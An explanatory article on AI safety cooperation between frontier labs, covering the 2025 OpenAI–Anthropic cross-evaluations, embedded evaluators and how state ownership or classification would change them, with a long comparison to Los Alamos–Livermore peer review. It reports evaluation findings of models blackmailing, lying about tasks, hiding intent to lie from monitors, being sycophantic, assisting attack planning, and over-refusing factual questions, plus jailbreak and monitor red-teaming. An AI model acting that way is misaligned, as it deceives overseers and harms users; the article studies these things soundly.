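# AI Safety Cooperation Between Laboratories, and Voluntary International Commitments, if the State Takes Control

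## The industry channels and what state control would mean

AI safety cooperation between laboratories is the exchange of safety knowledge and safety promises among companies that otherwise compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known of these companies, called frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They built their cooperation as private firms, whose managers decide whom to talk to and whose lawyers decide what may be shared. For the most part, no statute or treaty obliges them to share anything with each other. In 2026 American politicians on the left and the right began to talk about the state taking a share in these companies, and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department each tried to direct one of them. Whether the cooperation would survive a takeover depends a good deal on the kind of cooperation and the kind of control.

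### What the companies exchange

In a cross-lab evaluation, one developer runs its own safety tests on another developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 and published the results. Each had to give a rival's staff access to its models so they could ask hostile questions and record the answers.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members share information about threats, such as new ways around a model's safeguards or patterns of misuse that one company has seen and others may soon face.

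At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies publicly agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. The commitments are voluntary, and the main consequence of breaking one is damage to the company's reputation.

Since 2023, Western and Chinese AI researchers, some with ties to companies, have also held private dialogues and signed joint statements. They share judgments about risk, such as which capabilities should alarm both sides.

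Government secrecy would affect some of the four channels more than others. Promises are already public. Test access and threat information are useful because they are not public, and the scientists' dialogues depend on people of different nationalities being free to discuss their work.

### Four degrees of state control

The mildest form of state control is a minority public stake, in which the state owns some of the shares and the company continues to run itself. The US government already holds such stakes in other industries. It took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Reuters columnist Mike Dolan lists later stakes in rare-earth and quantum computing firms. Several proposals for public stakes in AI companies emerged within about a week. At the start of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would hold 50% of the big AI companies and give the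 public a role in steering the technology. The news outlet NOTUS then reported preliminary talks between senior officials and AI companies about firms voluntarily ceding shares, with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among the participants. President Trump told reporters that he would look into the idea. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, and that Anthropic was not taking part in the plan.

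OpenAI's Altman was floating the idea that the leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a 5% stake in the company would be worth about $48 billion, and the half that Sanders proposed would be worth about $480 billion.

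The rights attached to a public stake matter more than its size. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants any such stake held in a ring-fenced fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with votes capped or suspended and no power over what models produce. A passive owner like this could not stop a company from sending a test result to a competitor. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions among current proposals the "golden share", which would give a government a veto when public safety is at risk. A golden share can be a tiny fraction of a company and still block a release. Sanders's proposed 50% stake can barely be called a minority, and if those shares carried votes, the government could probably get its way on most things, including what the company tells its rivals.

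Legal compulsion overrides particular company decisions without changing who owns the company. The clearest example is the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026. According to Lawfare, the dispute had been building since January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until Friday at 5 p.m. to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the federal government extensive powers to make private industry put national security needs first (Vaid, 2026, *Pentagon gives ultimatum to Anthropic over AI curbs*). It might also label the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation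 normally reserved for firms from rival nations.

Amodei refused, and in the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats its model, Claude, as essential to it. By Friday the administration had apparently chosen the supply-chain label over the Defense Production Act, giving the military six months to move to other suppliers, and Anthropic sued.

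So the statute's reach over AI safeguards went untested. Rozenshtein (2026), writing for Lawfare the day after the meeting, thought the legal answer would depend on exactly what the government demanded, and found ambiguities in the Act that help each side. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift limits the company had set on the use of its own model. The state can therefore put pressure on a company's safety promises even when the company is entirely privately owned.

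Private operation under a classified government contract is a larger step. The American model for it is the government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory. The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons. A contractor at each site employs the scientists and manages the work, but the government decides what they work on and what they may tell outsiders.

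Frontier labs already do some classified work. Amodei describes Anthropic as the first of them to put models on the government's classified networks and at the National Laboratories. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those deals mostly cover the use of a company's models in classified settings. Under a Los Alamos arrangement, the research that produces the models would also be secret, along with most of what a safety team learns from it.

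The most extreme form of state control is full ownership, or a single merged project. The best-known version of this idea is in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who expected the US government to gather frontier research into something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. This would particularly change cross-lab evaluation. If OpenAI and Anthropic became two divisions of one project, one could still test the other's models, but only if their common superior allowed or ordered it.

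### Secrecy and nationality

Two bodies of rules would do most of the work of closing a channel, and they exclude different people.

When a government classifies information, it legally restricts access to people who have a clearance and a need to know. An official decides that disclosure would damage national security and assigns the information a level, such as Secret or Top Secret. A person needs a clearance at that level, which the United States ordinarily grants only to its own citizens, after a background investigation. Need to know means that the person's job must also require the particular item, so two scientists with the same clearance, working on neighbouring programmes, may be forbidden to compare notes.

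Export controls depend on nationality and can cover unclassified technology. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if both people are in the same office in San Francisco. The rule applies broadly to software that runs as an online service. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns companies that deemed exports can occur when foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool that automatically sends requests to it.

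If an American engineer at OpenAI wanted to test an Anthropic model, export controls would not stop her, but classification would unless she held a clearance and someone ruled that a competitor's employee needed to know. A British colleague on the same team could face both restrictions. A Chinese scientist at a private dialogue would be shut out of classified work entirely, and an American would need a licence to describe controlled technology to him.

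### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, the United States applied the nationality rule to a frontier model. On June 9, Anthropic had released two models built on the same underlying system, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States. The directive gave no details of the security concern.

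The Commerce Department had issued the directive. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, notes that Axios reported Anthropic would need a licence for any "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review calls the directive the first known use of American export control powers against a particular frontier model.

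A safety finding by another company prompted the export controls on Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, and most of the detailed public account comes from it. The government may also have had reasons it did not disclose. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports anonymous claims that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the same weakness.

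On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, more than a hundred companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 it lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic went further and promised to give designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, notify them promptly of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

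Anthropic had let the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, probe Fable's safeguards before launch. The directive, as Anthropic describes it, had no exception for British testers, and would have had none for a foreign engineer at a rival lab. One firm's researchers found a weakness in another firm's product, and within days of its launch the product was off the market. That may make companies more cautious about how much test access they offer competitors.

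But the episode also produced more cooperation. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a technique on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have helped on June 12, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of the Amazon finding. The firms still share safety knowledge with each other, but the government is now one of its main readers.

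### Where matters stood in December 2026

No government had nationalized a frontier lab by the beginning of December 2026. The equity talks had produced proposals but no reported transfer of shares. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes the heads of the large labs still speaking as owners and managers of private businesses on November 30. That day Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and government power to block training runs or releases. In the eleven weeks since his first essay on the subject, the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new law had followed.

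Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, and that nationalization in practice begins with equity stakes, export controls, dependence on government purchases and national-security vetoes. By this looser definition, nationalization was well under way by July.

Opinion about going further is divided, and not along party lines. Altman said in March 2026 that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work), but that this didn't seem very likely on the current path. Futurism, which reports the remark, also quotes Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, who warned that an industry that takes people's office jobs and snubs the military is inviting nationalization. Elon Musk called that a good point. The journalist Spencer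 Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of it.

Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning ownership, and the "soft" kind, which works through equity stakes and profit-sharing, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects both to replace competition with political choices about which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Mike Masnick also criticizes equity stakes, observing in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) that the people giving the federal government shares in private companies spent the previous administration calling their opponents socialists.

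Amodei's November request to Congress falls under compulsion by law, though this time the request came from one of the companies that would have to obey. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and startups can't.

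## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and on August 27 they published the results together. The exercise is still the best evidence of what one frontier lab can learn by testing another's models. It required less access than one might expect.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on the market, and the testers used them through the companies' public APIs, the interfaces that outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the external safety filters that would otherwise have blocked the hostile questions, but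 left the models' safety training unchanged.

The two labs didn't have quite equal access. Some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's staff could read Claude's reasoning and quoted from it, but Anthropic's staff had to leave out every test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning. They also skipped o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with their tools.

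### What the tests found

OpenAI ran four families of tests. The first covered the instruction hierarchy, under which a model should obey its built-in rules first, then the developer who deploys it, then the user. In one test, the tester tried to trick the model into revealing a password in its hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score. When a user pushed a model over a long conversation to break its hidden instructions, the Claude models resisted slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the rest.

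To test resistance to jailbreaking, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. But when OpenAI's staff reviewed the errors by hand, they attributed most of the gap to the automatic grader. In one case, the tester asked how a landlord could hide his contempt for certain tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful screening criteria, and the grader counted that as a failure.

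In the hallucination tests, the models answered factual questions without web browsing. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 answered far more often, so it got more right and more wrong. On short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

In the last family of tests, OpenAI looked for scheming, such as lying about a task or secretly underperforming. It had built 13 simulated work situations with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and ran each one 100 times. In one, a model can get access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. It noticed that o3 tended to state openly in its reasoning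 that it was about to lie, while Opus 4 often signalled this in more evasive language, which makes it harder to monitor.

Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals invented situations and played the people in them, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", and they rated o3 as good as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. With a permissive system prompt, they often helped simulated users who wanted to plan terrorist attacks or buy nuclear materials on the dark web, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough.

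Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which sometimes extended to encouraging apparent delusions. In separate scenarios, modified so the reasoning models could run in them, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. In a last experiment, where an automated investigator had no list of scenarios to follow, o3 lost its advantage over the Claude models.

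Both companies warned against using these numbers to rank the models. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, and human testers had found many of its conversational attacks while working on particular models, so other models might have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. All the scenarios were artificial, and some models' reasoning included remarks that they were probably being tested.

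### What a competitor adds

A company's testers tend to look where they have looked before, and a competitor's team brings different habits. Bowman and colleagues argue that designing test scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all. Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and quasi-spiritual conversations. OpenAI described these tests as less conventional and found them useful for that reason.

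However, the exercise mostly confirmed known problems. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched problems it was already working on. It had also released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, so the published results described models it had begun to replace. The exercise was probably more useful to the public than to the companies, because each company published some results that were favorable to its competitor, which companies rarely do in their own safety reports.

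Anthropic's team wrote that closely coordinated exercises like this one would be a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. The team thought that publishing the tests for anyone to run was a better way to reach many developers.

The arrangement also depended on goodwill, which was already declining. Weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and that its terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that comparing models was standard practice. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes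 OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, OpenAI's communications chief called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But a safety team and a product team can ask a model the same question for different purposes. The company that owns the model decides which purpose it believes is the real one, and it can later reverse that decision.

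### Attempts to repeat it

No second exercise between the two companies had become public by early December 2026. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to agreeing on one. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, the deal would have legally bound each company to give the other API access to its commercial models and not to keep data from the tests.

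Accounts differ on what happened to the deal. Mint described the negotiations as continuing. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) did the same, and noted that nobody had presented the pact as complete. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a summary that said the companies had got as far as drawing up contracts, then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The word "neared" in the original headline fits that account better.

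Ehsan, who writes for an investor site, suggests two likely obstacles. One is distillation, the use of a strong model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, because testers have access to those answers. The other is liability. If a competitor warns a company in writing about a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, anyone who later sues has evidence that the company knew. He concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary, because whichever company agrees first takes on a legal risk that the others avoid. This is a plausible inference about corporate lawyers in general, but no account from inside the talks supports it.

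OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption (Digi.no, *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*).

### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

Outside organisations have taken over much of the work that competitors might have done for each other. The most prominent is METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it non-public information about the AI agents they use internally, without having to share that information with one another.

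In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

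The first results came within three weeks and were mixed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI is one of those developers, so Anthropic could hardly have shown it the same evidence if OpenAI had done the testing.

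One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks at OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Staff from the four organisations may see unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the task. OpenAI called this a first phase, with reports and longer embedded engagements to follow. It had therefore only partly fulfilled its half of the pledge by December.

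### The same exercise under state control

Government ownership and classification would affect cross-lab testing differently. If a government bought OpenAI outright but kept selling its models through a public API, Anthropic's testers could still send their questions, though a government official might have to approve the relaxed filters. If OpenAI stayed private but its newest model became classified, Anthropic testers who lacked security clearance could not send it any questions.

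With a minority public stake, the companies' managers would still authorize the tests, choose the staff and decide what to publish. A golden share is the exception, because a competitor's bad report could trigger the government's veto, which gives a company another reason not to invite the competitor in. The stake might also cover only one of the two labs, since Anthropic was reportedly taking no part in the equity plan. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to give a list of Claude's weaknesses to a company part-owned by the government that had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the government held shares in both labs, it would have less reason as an investor to mind one learning from the other, although their managers would mind just as much.

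A statute could order every frontier lab to submit to tests by its competitors, which would remove the advantage of staying out that Ehsan describes. The companies would still supply the testers, and they could publish whatever the statute allowed. But the state can also use its powers to shut testers out, as the June 2026 export directive showed. While it was in force, nobody at OpenAI could have tested Fable 5. Because the directive applied to only one company, Anthropic could have gone on testing OpenAI's models while OpenAI could not test Anthropic's newest. OpenAI's complaint in 2025 suggests that such one-sidedness causes resentment.

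Under a classified contract, a lab might keep a public business alongside its secret work. The 2025 exercise used only public models, so the two companies could repeat it on whatever they still sold. They would learn less and less from it if the strongest models stayed classified. The contracting department would decide who had access to those models, and only cleared staff could test them. Their findings would also be classified, apart from whatever an official agreed to release. Cleared testers would ordinarily need permission even to complain in public about a redaction, which METR's team at Anthropic can do freely.

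Secrecy might improve a few tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessors can be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack data or expertise. For instance, Anthropic's auditor could record that GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponize anthrax, but a specialist with a security clearance could better judge whether the instructions would work.

If only one lab worked under classification, information would mostly flow to that lab. Its staff could still open an account with the private lab and test the public models, but the private lab could not test the classified lab's models in return. Classification would also limit outside evaluators. METR's comparison of four companies depended on one team having access to all four, and an evaluator cleared to work at the classified lab could not tell colleagues at the private lab what she had learned.

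State ownership of both labs would remove most of the commercial obstacles, because the government would have no reason to fear that one lab might distil the other's model or use a warning from the other in court. The government could also order much deeper access than the companies gave each other in 2025. Anthropic's testers could read the private reasoning they lacked then, and OpenAI's engineers could fix the tool formats that caused errors in their models. If the government owned only one lab, it could use its legal powers to force the private lab to accept tests by the state-owned one, while refusing to let the private lab run tests in return.

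Independence is harder to preserve. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they examine, and two divisions with the same employer are not independent in that sense. A critical report would go to a superior responsible for both divisions. The public might still get to read it if the work were unclassified, but if it were classified, need-to-know rules could keep even the other division from seeing it.

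How much remained to compare would depend on how far the merger went. Two divisions that each trained their own models could test each other's, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The US government has long maintained a similar arrangement between its two main nuclear design laboratories. If the project trained a single model, two teams could still test it with different scenarios, which would keep some of the benefit. But without a second model for comparison, they might mistake a fault in the project's training methods for something all models do. After a few years of sharing tools and managers, the two teams would probably also start to miss the same problems.

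## Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work

The United States has owned two rival nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. Both design the nuclear explosive inside a warhead, and their scientists regularly check each other's warheads in classified reviews. These reviews are the closest precedent for cross-lab evaluation between state-owned AI labs. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts, such as the radar and the firing system. The Department of Energy supervises all three through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

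### Why the government wanted a rival

Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs and had no American competitor for almost a decade. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb, and he and his allies in the Air Force pressed for a second laboratory, which was set up at Livermore. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered, Livermore's task was to pursue different designs from those of Los Alamos. Competition would make both laboratories more inventive, and a separate group of designers was less likely to share Los Alamos's blind spots.

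Livermore started more modestly than that. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, had resisted a second laboratory. The Commission gave way partly because the physicist Ernest Lawrence could start one cheaply, with a site already in use at Livermore and young physicists who had done well in an earlier weapons test. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 employees, mainly to support Los Alamos. Its own first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, had such low yields that observers called them "fizzles".

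Livermore's designs began to succeed in 1955, so the government waited about three years for a competent rival to Los Alamos. A state that merged its AI labs and later regretted it might face a similar wait for a second competent lab. If it took over OpenAI and Anthropic and kept them separate, it would have two experienced teams from the start.

The rivalry became intense. Bartman (2023), writing for Los Alamos, repeats a Livermore scientist's joke from the late 1980s: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy." The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, although the University of California managed both throughout. Teller said of one dispute in the 1970s that the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest".

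In those years, however, the main check on a design was to explode it. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Reviews by the other laboratory were rarer and less formal than they are now, and often followed a failed test. In one famous case, Los Alamos showed that Livermore's X-ray laser, which was to be powered by a nuclear bomb, was not feasible.

### Review without nuclear tests

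The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Since then, designers have had to use old test data, smaller experiments and imperfect computer simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The laboratories began to review each other's work much more often. The National Academies estimate that each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 reviews a year of weapons or the science behind them. About half of these are internal, and the rest include someone from another laboratory or from outside the weapons complex.

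Los Alamos and Livermore simulate warheads with different computer codes and different assumptions about physics. For example, they developed separate equations of state for plutonium, which describe how the metal behaves under extreme pressure and temperature. If both get similar results, they have more reason to trust them, and if the results differ, they try to find out why. They settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium by examining where each laboratory's approach did and did not fit the data.

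In the most thorough comparison, which began in 1996, two teams spent several years independently reassessing the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. Each team studied the weapon's design, test history and inspection record. The laboratories replaced this programme with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

The main review today is the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which the NNSA and the directors of the two design laboratories started in 2008. Each director chooses questions about the safety, reliability and effectiveness of the weapons his laboratory is responsible for. A team at the other laboratory investigates these questions with its own models and reports directly to the director who chose them. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) lists four Livermore teams that assess Los Alamos weapons, one each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78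 and W88 warheads. The teams share preliminary findings with Los Alamos's technical staff in April and brief its director in August.

The director also appoints a red team, a group of experts from all three laboratories who look for flaws in the assessments. Congress made red teams compulsory in 2003. The cross-laboratory teams have weaker legal protection, because the U.S. Code allows the head of the NNSA to establish them but does not require it.

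### Who sees the results

By the end of September, each director signs a letter on the condition of the laboratory's weapons. The director must state whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing to fix any problem, and summarize what the red team and the other laboratory found. The letter goes to the secretaries of energy and defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their two departments. The secretaries may add their own conclusions but must send the letter unaltered to the President, who forwards it to Congress by mid-March.

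The cycle takes about 14 months, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by Congress's auditors. If a problem urgently required a nuclear test, officials would tell the President and Congress at once. The President also receives a separate letter from the commander of US Strategic Command, which gives the White House a view that does not come from the laboratories' directors. The commander is responsible for the use of the weapons and takes advice from retired weapons experts.

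Classification doesn't stop the two laboratories from learning about each other's mistakes, because their reviewers have clearances and their assignments give them a need to know. But the letters and technical reviews are classified, so the public and uncleared scientists can't read them.

The letter gives even the President and Congress only a summary of the other laboratory's criticism, and the director whose weapons it concerns writes that summary. Livermore's teams deliver their written reports to Los Alamos in December, more than two months after the director signs the letter. The secretaries may not alter the letter, but a director could still soften the criticism when summarizing it.

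### What the National Academies found

The committee behind the 2015 study, made up of experts with security clearances, visited all three laboratories and judged their peer review "healthy and robust". It looked for cases in which reviewers had missed a problem and found no clear example. But it also found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course.

The National Academies give two reasons for the short list. The laboratories' teams usually get things right, and much of the benefit comes before the reviewers arrive. Designers who know an expert is coming recalculate everything, and they are more likely than the reviewers to notice a subtle mistake.

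This is plausible, but the lack of known failures is weak evidence that the reviews work. The NNSA sponsored the study, and the committee relied on each laboratory to choose suitable speakers and topics. Because nobody has exploded one of these warheads since 1992, an error both laboratories share could go unnoticed for a long time.

Some of the most useful corrections came from outsiders. Sandia's own reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety signal. A reviewer from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, found it despite never having worked on weapons systems. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The committee warned that a laboratory's own reviewers can be too close to the work to recognize subtle weaknesses, and recommended that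 Sandia use more outside experts.

It also criticized Los Alamos and Livermore for having little written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to invite and what to do about the findings. Some observers worried that the two laboratories were becoming too similar, because staff and managers moved between them and the NNSA encouraged them to share codes and methods. The committee therefore asked the directors to watch the make-up of review panels.

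The committee's harshest criticism was about a competition to design a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each laboratory's team criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by officials from the NNSA and the Defense Department. Both designs improved as a result, but the teams had no chance to settle technical objections among themselves before they faced the officials who would choose between the designs. The meeting caused resentment at both laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that persisted when the committee reported years later. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone had built a prototype.

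The committee worried most that the reviewers would lose their skills. There had been no full design competition since 1992, and within about a decade neither laboratory would have anyone left who had designed and tested a nuclear weapon. The committee proposed regular competitions to build prototypes that would never enter the stockpile. It expected the proposal to be controversial, since critics might say it would help start a new arms race.

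### Why the arrangement works

The two laboratories have stayed different enough to disagree. They share Livermore's supercomputers, but Mark Herrmann, who directs weapons physics and design at Livermore, told Bartman that keeping their codes separate was "a very explicit decision". Two AI divisions could likewise share chips and data centres while training their models in different ways. Both divisions would have to keep training frontier models, because a team that only read another team's results would gradually become less able to criticize them.

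The government also has a strong reason to pay for disagreement between the laboratories. It wants to know whether its warheads will work, and since 1992 it has not been able to find out by exploding one. It relied on reviews much less when it could still run tests. A state AI project could run its models whenever it liked, so its managers might conclude that they didn't need a second laboratory to check them. They would still need one for the worst failures, because a model's behaviour in an artificial test may not show what it would do with real power, and nobody can safely stage a real catastrophe to find out.

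Staff at both laboratories hold clearances and work for the same owner, so Los Alamos can give Livermore's reviewers secret design data without fearing that Livermore will use it to take customers, at least while no contract is at stake. Under the 2008 process, the results go to the director who asked for them and have no direct effect on funding. Current and former directors said the process succeeded because neither laboratory wins or loses.

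The replacement warhead competition created the opposite incentives. If a government used cross-lab tests to decide which AI division received the next computing cluster, it should expect similar resentment. Each division would have a reason to exaggerate the other's faults and hide its own.

### Limits as a model for AI

Independent reviewers have no right of access to the weapons laboratories. Some outsiders, including British ones, take part by invitation, and they need clearance to see secret work. The laboratories' contacts with Russian and Chinese weapons scientists did not extend to reviewing each other's warheads. An AI project run the same way could invite an evaluator from METR or the UK's AI institute, or it could invite nobody. Without outside reviewers, it might miss the kind of thing the British reviewer discovered at Sandia.

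Leaving findings unpublished would also do more harm in AI than in nuclear weapons. A flaw in the W76 warhead matters mostly to the people who maintain it, but a method of getting past one AI model's safeguards may work on models from other companies and countries, whose developers could protect their users if they knew about it.

The Air Force and Navy can also ignore the reviewers. The National Academies describe cases in which a review found a problem and recommended a remedy that the Air Force or Navy did not adopt, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. The committee still thought these reviews were useful because they gave decision-makers options. But the armed services and the laboratories belong to the same government, and without publication there is little outside pressure to act. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their criticisms of each other's models, any business that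 used those models could read the criticisms and change supplier.

An annual cycle would also be too slow for a state AI project, which would need reviews before each major release and probably during training. Los Alamos and Livermore reassess a few weapon types that change little from year to year, whereas OpenAI released a new flagship model between testing Anthropic's models and publishing the results. The project would need someone with the authority to delay a release if the reviewers found a serious problem. At the weapons laboratories, the red team and the other laboratory's reviewers only advise the director, who decides what to tell the government.

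## The Frontier Model Forum

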